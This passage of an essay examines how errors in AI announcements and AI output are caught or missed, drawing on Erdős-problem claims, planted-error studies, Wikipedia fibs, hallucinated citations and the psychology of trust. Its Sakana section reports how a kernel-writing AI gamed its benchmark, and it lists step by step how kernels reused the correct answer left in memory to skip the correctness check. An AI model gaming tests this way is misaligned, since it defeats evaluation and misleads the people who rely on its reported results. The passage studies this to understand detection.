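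Bloom could correct the claim at once because he had chosen the label and knew about the references. But an ordinary reader who looked up one of the ten problems before Bloom updated its entry would have seen the word "open" and concluded that Weil was right.

The alternative was to find the old papers, which was very hard. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) explains why professionals had missed them. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper. The paper that answers problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument is in an earlier paper in German.

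The paper, whose fourteen authors include Weil, describes the achievement as "locating previously published solutions". Locating them was useful. Sawhney, who wrote that part with Sellke, had spent time as a graduate student on an Erdős problem before discovering that someone had already solved it.

The error lay in this claim, not in a limit of AI, which has since proved major results that really were open. Anyone who took the October episode as evidence that AI couldn't do original mathematics was proved wrong within eight months. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Nine leading mathematicians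 commented on the proof in a paper that OpenAI released with it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe AI's solutions to this and two other famous problems as "a watershed moment". Bloom was also the person who had corrected Weil, so that correction was not a general dismissal of AI mathematics.

People kept confusing "open" with "unsolved", including people who knew about the mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 on Bloom's site. He believed that he and his friend Liam Price had the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now "fallen for this twice", and asked the other users to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve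 problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

Companies can avoid the problem by reporting new solutions separately from those found in earlier work. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind tested its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported that it had solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more, rather than announcing thirteen solutions.

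### Sakana's fast programs

The third case is a speedup figure that came from a faulty test. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit. Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels, and Lange called the dataset "verified" in *The AI CUDA Engineer*.

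A reader who posts as @main_horse tested some of them and found that the system had cheated. Sakana thanked this reader by name in a statement that *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company admitted that the system had exploited the memory of the testing code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana also apologized and promised to revise its paper.

Sakana's statement doesn't give the details, but the exploit was probably a known bug in KernelBench, a public set of tasks on which Sakana had evaluated the system. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training another AI to write kernels, describes it. It works like this:

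1. The testing code runs a trusted program and leaves the correct answer in the computer's memory.
2. It then runs the new kernel, which receives the same piece of memory for its own answer.
3. The kernel computes only part of the answer, or none of it, and leaves the rest of the memory alone.
4. The testing code finds the correct answer there and gives the kernel a pass, along with a very short running time.

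A viewer of Sakana's announcement would have seen only the speed. An implausibly high speed can be a clue, and METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) shows that an expert could act on it. Days before Sakana's launch, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, inspected its own KernelBench results by hand and threw out one that was "way too fast". It believed this kernel had picked up the correct answer from memory. Sakana had also caught and discarded some early results that reused PyTorch's answers, so it knew its system could cheat in this general way, but it still missed other cases.

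In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. These figures don't come from the February kernels, but they show how much a bad test can inflate an average. The problem also went beyond Sakana. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

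### What made detection possible

Cursor and Sakana had both published the material that outsiders used against them, so embedding-shapes and @main_horse didn't need permission or inside help. Publishing the code also protected Cursor, because other developers could look up how it used Servo and show that the accusation was exaggerated. If Cursor had published only the video, neither side could have proved its case.

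It also mattered that the tests were easy to run and had clear results. Anyone who doubted embedding-shapes could try to compile the browser with a handful of commands. A mathematician could check the objection to Barreto's proof by reading one paper. polyglotfacto's criticism of the browser's design may well be more important than the 34 errors, but a reader has to know how browsers work to judge it. The drawback of such simple tests is that they settle only narrow questions. The compiler errors showed that particular versions were broken, and people who treated them as proof that the agents had achieved nothing were reading too much into them.

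Checking the Erdős claims depended on a person who kept the relevant record. Bloom, who did so, has been useful even when the mathematics was right. In May 2026, a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, with proofs that a computer had checked. Such a check can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to know which question the proof answers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine results concerned seven problems, two of which are still open because the agent had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

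Many fields have no such person. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years, and it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer. They found the other half themselves and were excited to have an exact solution. Then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. They warned that even seasoned researchers can mistake a published result for a new one. Carefully checked collections of problems can contain the same mistake. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems, dropped one after a second review because its answer was already in the literature.

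### What would have happened otherwise?

Without these advantages, the outcome would probably have differed from case to case. The Erdős claim would most likely still have been corrected, but more slowly. Bubeck had already written in public that problem 339 was an old result, and Sellke knew what GPT-5 had done. An outsider could also have repeated the search, since GPT-5 Pro found the solution to problem 339 on the first attempt from a screenshot of Bloom's page. But they would have needed a reason to doubt a vice president of OpenAI, and they wouldn't have had Bloom's authority.

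If Sakana had kept its kernels private, people would still have learned about the bug in KernelBench. METR had already noticed its effect, and *Kevin* described it in July 2025, five months after Sakana's launch. Readers could then have suspected that Sakana's numbers were wrong, but only Sakana could have confirmed it.

The browser is the most worrying case. Without access to the code, the public would have had only a video, a blog post and Truell's word, and only people at Cursor could have known that the latest version didn't compile. Goldman's article, published a week after embedding-shapes's critique, gives some idea of how the story would have looked. It describes the browser as buggy and incomplete but doesn't mention the failed builds.

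This gives companies an incentive to withhold their code. Cursor was embarrassed because it had released its code, and a competitor that released only a video would have been safe from the same criticism. The record of known flaws is also skewed, because hidden flaws come to light mostly in demonstrations that are open enough to check. A closed demonstration with no known flaws may be one that nobody could test.

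Even when a proof is public, correct and easy to check, it doesn't show how many failures came before it. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced AI proofs "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publish their successes and often don't disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. The DeepMind team did disclose that it had tried 353 problems, so outsiders can work out that its agent succeeded on fewer than 3% of them, even by the team's own count.

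## How many known errors do crowds and reviewers miss?

As the launch cases showed, a list of errors that somebody caught can't give a detection rate. Two methods avoid this selection problem. In a *planted-error study*, researchers insert errors, so they know the total, and count how many other people find. In an audit, somebody rechecks material that has already passed inspection for missed errors. Auditors miss errors too, so an audit gives only a minimum for the number missed. The studies below come from journals, Wikipedia, AI conferences and software, so their rates are only rough guides to what viewers of a launch video would catch.

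### What reviewers miss

Peer reviewers should be much better than an audience at finding errors, because they are experts, have the whole text, and have been asked by an editor to look. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They planted nine major and five minor errors in the methods of each of three papers, then sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors, or 29%. Two of the three groups then received training, which had only a slight effect, and the averages for the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers reported only about one in five of the minor errors, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*.

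These figures count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. A reviewer who finds three fatal flaws has little reason to look for a fourth. A participant in another BMJ test, which had eight planted errors, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered a fuller review on request.

That probably isn't the main explanation, though, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had less reason to stop early and still found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

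A journal can make up for some of this by asking several reviewers. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of them would catch it 66% of the time. Under the many-eyes formula, 400 reviewers would be practically certain to catch it, but journals don't use that many. The formula also assumes that when one reviewer misses an error, the next is no less likely to catch it.

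AI reviewers are useful for testing that assumption because a researcher can give the same paper to a dozen of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems between March and June 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Companies have since released stronger models, so the individual scores are dated, but the overlap between the systems is still interesting. Together they caught 93 errors. Refine.ink caught only 57, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors.

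If the eleven systems' misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 tries, and Litvak could have expected them to find every error rather than ninety-three. Instead, they all missed the same seven. Litvak had created each of these by deleting something rather than inserting something false. In one paper, for example, the missing text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Some of the eleven systems were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap but not why all seven errors were omissions. Viewers of a demonstration face the same difficulty when a company leaves out its failed attempts, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

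Litvak's study has weaknesses. An AI system judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the matches by hand. The study also didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. The comments that didn't match a planted error could be sensible criticisms of the original papers, nonsense or a mixture.

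Other researchers have designed ways around that problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds a clean copy of each paper and uses objections to it to measure false alarms. But a clean copy may still contain its original authors' mistakes. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers instead examined 316 objections that an AI checker had raised against 60 published papers and decided whether each mistake was real.

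### What volunteers miss on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is closer to a viral demonstration than a journal is, because nobody has to check anything and anyone may object. In November and December 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus added 36 false statements to articles about philosophers. In the 48 hours after each was added, editors removed 15, marked 3 as needing a citation and left 18 alone, according to his *Fibs in Wikipedia*.

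In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson (2008) reports that editors responded to 18 errors in a median time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and only one response took longer than a day. The other 18 errors were still there after two days. The response times alone would suggest that Wikipedia fixes errors within hours, because they leave out the errors that remained. This is a good reason to distrust the short detection lags in the launch cases.

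The half of the false claims that editors removed does not obviously differ from the half they missed. They removed a claim that Boethius had lost two fingers as a child, but left in a claim that the philosopher McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. Luck evidently mattered, since a fib about David Hume's wrestling career survived for 52 hours, until a vandal filled a nearby passage with obscenities. The editor who cleaned them up noticed the fib two minutes later.

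Some of the catches also led to others. The editor who removed a fib about Carl Hempel then removed the next two that Magnus had entered, in order, and all three had lasted for the same time to within about a minute. Wikipedia publicly lists each contributor's changes, so one suspicious edit can expose the rest. This may explain the most encouraging result, reported in Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted obscure errors, such as a false Oscar for a Disney film, and expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours. If he made the edits from one account, a single catch could have exposed them all, a risk Magnus had tried to avoid.

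Magnus repeated the test in 2022 with 33 of the same fibs. *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023) reports that editors corrected 12 of them, or 36%, within 48 hours. An adjusted figure from the first test also rounds to 36%, and *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) calls the results "surprisingly similar". The match is partly luck, because with only 33 fibs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 53%.

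Neither test shows how long the remaining fibs would have lasted. In 2022, Magnus removed them after 48 hours to avoid misleading readers. Gregory Kohs left false claims in 30 articles for longer and found that 63% lasted for weeks or months (Durusau, 2015, *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*).

Errors that nobody planted can last even longer. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes an audit of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. For citations added before the retraction, the median time to correction was 3.68 years. The underlying study, *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), counts a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or added a notice that readers could see. These errors are hard to catch by looking up the source, because the paper exists and the citation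 was fine when the editor added it. A reader would have to check whether the paper had since been retracted.

### Comments that look attentive

People who don't point out an error may never have read the sentence containing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) therefore used a task in which people had to write about the text in front of them. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. They picked the better answer in each pair, much like the people AI companies pay to help train chatbots. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why.

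Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's definition. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had picked an answer explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The swapped answer said that Lucifer *was* a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% makes people look blinder than they probably were, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had picked. The written explanations tell a more complicated story:

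| What the explanation contained | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 |
| Only vague praise or criticism | 71 |

In the 69 cases, people may have written from memory without reading the new page closely. The 42, or 21%, are the clearest evidence that people were fooled. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious.

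Wu's study has other limits. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and AI models did most of the sorting into categories. Many participants may not have cared much which answer was better, since participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Most importantly, a swapped choice is not a factual error, so the study doesn't show that people miss 91% of the errors in AI output.

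In the experiment, the explanations people wrote for swapped answers were as long as those for their real choices, and took about as much time. A thoughtful comment under a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that its writer checked anything.

### Invented citations at an AI conference

Planted errors might be harder to find than natural ones, or simply different, so an audit of errors that nobody planted is also useful. NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences for AI research, and at least three reviewers assess each submission. In January 2026, the company GPTZero published *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, which lists citations that pointed to works that don't exist or badly garbled the details of real ones. They scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and confirmed 100 such citations. These appeared in 51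 papers according to the text, or 53 according to the table heading, which is about 1% of the papers scanned in either case.

Some of the citations were obviously wrong. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited "John Smith and Jane Doe". Most could be caught only with a search. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by main defect and classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who clicked on one of those and saw a real paper might have been reassured, as a viewer who looked up the Gouda figure might have been.

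GPTZero sells the tool that found the citations, and its article ends by advertising it. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that another conference, ICLR, has hired the company to check submissions. GPTZero therefore has a reason to find many errors, and its own staff confirmed them. But it published every citation with its objection, so anyone can check the list. The researchers behind one paper wrote in to say that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and supplied the correct one.

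The printed list matters because citation detectors can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a second attempt to count the fabricated references in surveys of AI research. The first attempt put the rate at 17%, but that figure was inflated by errors in how the researchers extracted and classified the citations. When they worked from the source files of 50 surveys instead, the rate fell to about 0.14%.

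The reviewers' failure rate also can't be calculated from GPTZero's 100 citations, because nobody has counted the fake citations that reviewers caught. NeurIPS rejected about three-quarters of its submissions, and reviewers may have spotted fake references in some of them. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics, reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, which led to rejections, but a final check still found more in over 100 accepted papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) compares submissions with accepted papers and finds that peer review filters out some of the papers with suspect references.

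It isn't entirely clear whether the NeurIPS reviewers were supposed to check for hallucinations. The conference's board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag them. However, the conference's written policy for that year makes authors responsible for not citing non-existent material, and allows them to use AI tools on that condition. The NeurIPS guidelines for writing a good review stress the technical side of the work.

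Asking reviewers to report any fake reference they see doesn't require them to look up every reference. A reviewer who reads the proofs carefully and skips the bibliography may be using their time well, and the board is right that a bad reference needn't invalidate a paper's results. The audit therefore suggests that three experts' approval covers only what they looked at, and it is poor evidence that experts can't spot fake citations.

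### Do many eyes find security flaws?

Raymond's many-eyes claim was about open-source software, where anyone can read the code. In one of the best-known tests, *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system Raymond had in mind. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a security flaw than files changed by fewer.

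Raymond could still be right despite this result, because large, complicated files tend to have both more developers and more flaws. Also, Meneely and Williams could count only the flaws that people had found. If more readers find more flaws, heavily read files should have more *known* flaws, while a file with none might be sound or might be unread. This selection problem makes the result hard to use as evidence for or against Raymond.

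Flaws that survived for years are stronger evidence of what reviewers miss. Heartbleed, which let attackers read parts of a server's memory, was in OpenSSL, the encryption software that a large share of websites relied on. The flaw was in a version released in March 2012 but became public only in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon had found it separately. AI has since found much older flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that tests written by an AI system had exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are famous for auditing their code.

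Raymond's defenders can reply that these programs had many users but few careful readers, so they never had enough eyeballs. That is probably true of OpenSSL. But if "enough" means however many it takes to find the flaw, the claim can't be proved wrong, and nobody can use it to judge whether a particular program is safe. A fairer defence is that public code allowed outsiders to find these flaws at all, as it did with Cursor's browser. However, the age of the flaws shows that outsiders can go decades without looking.

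### Polling a crowd instead of waiting for volunteers

Crowds do much better when someone asks them to judge accuracy. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues had 1,128 American laypeople rate the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The laypeople saw little more than the headlines, while three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

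This is consistent with the Wikipedia results, because polling a crowd removes several steps at which potential objectors drop out. The organizer picks the claim, points people to it and collects an answer from everyone, including people who would never have spoken up. Averaging the answers also lets one person's mistake cancel another's.

For example, suppose that a claim is false and each layperson has a 60% chance of judging it false. If fifteen people vote independently, the majority is right 79% of the time. Now suppose that the same fifteen people, with the same 60% chance of judging the claim false, see it in their feeds instead, and that only 1% of those who doubt a post say so. The chance that anyone objects is then about 9%.

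If most people share a misconception, so that each has, say, only a 40% chance of being right, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The professionals in the 2021 study also disagreed fairly often, so a crowd that matches them can still be wrong. Another 2021 study, *Moderating with the Mob*, by William Godel and colleagues, had less encouraging results. Laypeople and professionals evaluated 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, and neither simple averages of the laypeople's answers nor machine-learning models built on them matched the professionals.

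A viral demonstration is more like those fresh stories, because a layperson may not find much to look up yet. A poll also needs somebody to choose the question. Fifteen people told to check Gap's operating margin against its press release would very likely have caught Bing's error, but the hardest part was picking that number to check. Community Notes combines the two approaches, since volunteers decide which posts need a correction and other users then rate what they write.

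### Estimating the errors that two checkers missed

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many errors a demonstration contains, but two people who check it separately can estimate the number with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 5 are on both lists.

Ben's list works as a test for Ana. She caught 5 of his 15 errors, or a third. If she also caught a third of all the errors, and she caught 20, there must be 60. In general, if the checkers find *a* and *b* errors and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

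*a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different errors, so an estimated 30 remain.

| | Ben found it | Ben missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana found it | 5 | 15 |
| Ana missed it | 10 | 30 (estimated) |

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the two had shared 3 errors instead of 5, the estimate would have been 100. The estimate also depends on every listed error being real. If 5 of the errors that only Ana found were false alarms, she found only 15 real errors, and the estimate falls to 45.

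The most important assumption is independence, meaning that Ana is no more likely to catch an error Ben caught than one he missed. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the demonstration contains another 40 errors that neither of them has the expertise to recognize. Their lists don't change, so the formula still gives 60 errors with 30 unfound, when there are actually 100 with 70 unfound. Errors that vary in difficulty cause a milder version of the same problem. Both checkers tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would under independence, and the estimate is too low.

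Litvak's seven omissions are a real example. No system found them, so they couldn't appear in any overlap, and Litvak knew about them only from having planted them. But if Ana checks the numbers and Ben checks the wording, they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them, and the estimate will be too high.

On social media, the second checker has often read the first one's post. If Ben had started from Ana's list, their lists might have had 12 errors in common instead of 5. The formula would then give a total of 25 errors. Since they would have found 23, only two would appear to be left in the demonstration.

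## Why do individual viewers overlook AI errors?

Viewers who overlooked the error in Microsoft's Bing demonstration, which gave Gap's operating margin as 5.9%, may never have looked at the number, may have read it and believed it, or may have wondered about it but not bothered to open Gap's press release. These failures look the same from the outside but have different remedies. Replaying the video helps a viewer who missed the number, but not one who read it and found it plausible.

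### Not seeing the detail

People who are busy with one thing can fail to see something else in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a short film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. About half the viewers didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

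Even experts can miss things they aren't looking for. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and hid a picture of a gorilla in some of the scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Both experiments gave people a demanding task, and someone watching a launch video on a phone doesn't have one. People who watch the basketball film without counting usually see the gorilla, so the experiments don't show that half of all viewers miss an obvious error in a demonstration. A presenter running a launch, such as Yash Kumar when the baseball map came up, is more like the radiologists.

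A casual viewer probably misses details because the video moves on, the text is small, or they are busy cooking dinner. People also skim when they are supposed to be reading, as many participants in Wu's choice experiment apparently did. Viewers could avoid most of these problems by pausing the video, if they wanted to pause it.

### Seeing it without doubting it

How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In an experiment published in 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked this question after warning participants that some questions would contain mistakes. Participants read the questions aloud, so they can't simply have skipped the name. People did notice the mistake when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

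People can overlook an error even when they have the knowledge to expose it, which psychologists call *knowledge neglect*. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know the story is about Noah. A likely explanation is that they check only roughly whether the words fit together. They would notice if the question named Nixon, but Moses is close enough to Noah because both are Old Testament figures with stories about water.

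Viewers may have missed the error in the Gouda figure in Google's Gemini advertisement in the same way. Most of them presumably knew of other cheeses at least as popular, but Gouda is famous enough that a claim about its popularity may have sounded plausible. Knowledge neglect can't explain why people believed Bing's figure for Gap, because few of them had any relevant knowledge to neglect.

Viewers also overlook errors because people tend to mistake *fluency*, the ease with which they take in a text or image, for accuracy. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were slightly more likely to judge the readable statements true. Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that reading a false claim, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt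 worn by Scots, made people rate it as truer later, even if they knew that the skirt is a kilt.

Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is correct, so their errors should be unusually hard to doubt. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by having three members of their own research team evaluate three rounds of chatbot answers. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were poor. One question was about a trip to see Japan's cherry blossoms that had been moved to mid-May. The chatbot recommended three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would probably be gone. Evaluators rarely reported irrelevant material like this.

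The study had only three evaluators, so it can show that such lapses happen but not how common they are. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, which would require showing people the same errors in clumsy prose to see whether they caught more of them.

An early experiment with ChatGPT has the same gap, but it did measure how often people caught errors. Twelve people with programming backgrounds had 20 minutes to judge answers to real programming questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by people. They could search the web and run the code, but still failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven of them blamed ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations. People don't always know why they believed something, though, and these participants weren't persuaded by good prose alone, since they preferred the human answer about two-thirds of the time.

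### How well do people do when asked to judge?

Nobody tells viewers of a demonstration to look for mistakes. Experiments that do tell people to look show roughly how well they find mistakes when attention isn't the problem, and the results vary widely.

One of the most encouraging results comes from a brain-imaging study, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026). Its 27 participants each judged 120 items and were right 84% of the time. They caught 86% to 91% of each of the three types of hallucination, so they were apparently less accurate on the correct items. Some of their success at catching errors may have come from being too ready to call items wrong.

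The size of an error also affects whether people notice it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of true answers and of answers with minor or major hallucinations. People rated the minor hallucinations as more truthful than the major ones, but less truthful than the true answers. Warning people that the content might be inaccurate made them better at detecting hallucinations without significantly reducing their trust in the true answers.

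Medical trainees did much worse, detecting AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, according to *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025). *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) repeats that figure but incorrectly reports that the trainees' accuracy fell to 44.2% in complex clinical scenarios. In the 2025 paper, 44.2% is the score OpenAI's GPT-4o got on the clinical part of a medical exam, after experts had checked its explanations as well as its answers.

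In one study, 137 trainee general practitioners from four hospitals in China judged whether GPT-4o's exam answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and the trainees took the test in groups so that nobody could look things up. They judged 55% of the answers correctly. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 50%.

That average also hides a large imbalance. The paper's definitions are muddled, but the most natural reading is that the median trainee accepted 86% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, and so rejected only 26% of the errors. This fits the paper's description of the trainees as lenient. On this reading, "55% accuracy" is about twice the trainees' actual detection rate, because it also counts the right answers they accepted.

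The trainees erred on the side of trust, but people can also make both kinds of mistake at once. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training 20 images each of the kind submitted in everyday legal disputes, such as photos of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were real and half were AI-generated, and participants knew that some might be AI-generated. Excluding the 5% of responses that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time. They detected only 48.5% and 51.0% of the images from the two strongest generators, no better than chance.

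Participants also called 35.8% of the real images synthetic. The rate was highest for receipts, at 51.3%. Looking longer didn't seem to help. Participants were right on 72% of their fastest judgements, which took about 12 seconds, and on 61% of their slowest, which took about two minutes. The slowest judgements were presumably about harder images, so this doesn't show that thinking longer makes people less accurate.

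False alarms at that rate would far outnumber correct objections if fakes were rare. Suppose people with the same habits looked at 100 images, five of them synthetic. They would flag about three of the five, but also about 34 of the 95 real ones, so fewer than one objection in ten would be right. In practice, people would probably become less suspicious as they learned that fakes were rare, and would then miss more of them.

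Tan and colleagues tested whether people can tell where an image came from. Their results are relevant to viewers who suspect that a company staged or generated its demonstration, as some did with Meta's glasses. They are weak evidence of whether viewers would notice an error in an AI's answer, such as a wrong number in a table.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

A person may also accept an answer because of its source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions that most people can't answer from their own knowledge. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language, choosing between two possible answers each time. People answered alone, then talked to a language model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own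 answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its answers would have raised it to 75%. Using their own judgement therefore made people slightly less accurate on average. They showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong, since they moved less towards its answer in those cases. The half of participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

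Deferring is therefore often sensible, which makes it hard to discourage. If checking an answer takes five minutes and a system is wrong one time in four, someone who checks every answer will find an error about every 20 minutes. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, they will find one about every eight hours. Most people would stop checking long before that, so they may be less likely to catch the rare errors of a very good system than the frequent errors of a bad one.

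In the second study, online research did not correct misplaced trust in AI answers. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was about 74%, so they again did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

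The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer might confirm several true statements in GPT-4's explanation and conclude that the answer was right, missing the mistake in another statement. This is plausible, and someone who checked Bard's telescope claim could have been misled in a similar way by finding NASA's announcement of a "first".

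But the questions may have been hard, with misleading evidence online. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing AI answers and got 73% right. If GPT-4's answers had badly distorted the freelancers' research, we might expect these ten to have scored higher than the freelancers. The overall scores aren't conclusive, because seeing the answers could have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Comparing the two groups only on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would be a better test.

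### Doubting it without checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. If these answers described well what people do, errors in AI output would probably be noticed.

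The 75% is 669 of the 890 people who gave usable answers. That is 45% of the full sample, which included many people who don't use AI. Only 13% of the 890 said they always check. The survey had just asked how often AI gets things wrong, which may have made "yes, I check" seem like the responsible answer.

"Checking" can mean very little. A quarter of the 890 people mentioned comparing the output with other sources, while others mentioned reading it through or checking that the tone was right. Some said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, and one person who used it to save time called checking "an extra step".

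Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is an understandable way to save time, but as Kelley and colleagues point out, it fails for errors that are hard to spot. A person with this habit could have missed the error in Bing's figure for Gap, which didn't look suspicious.

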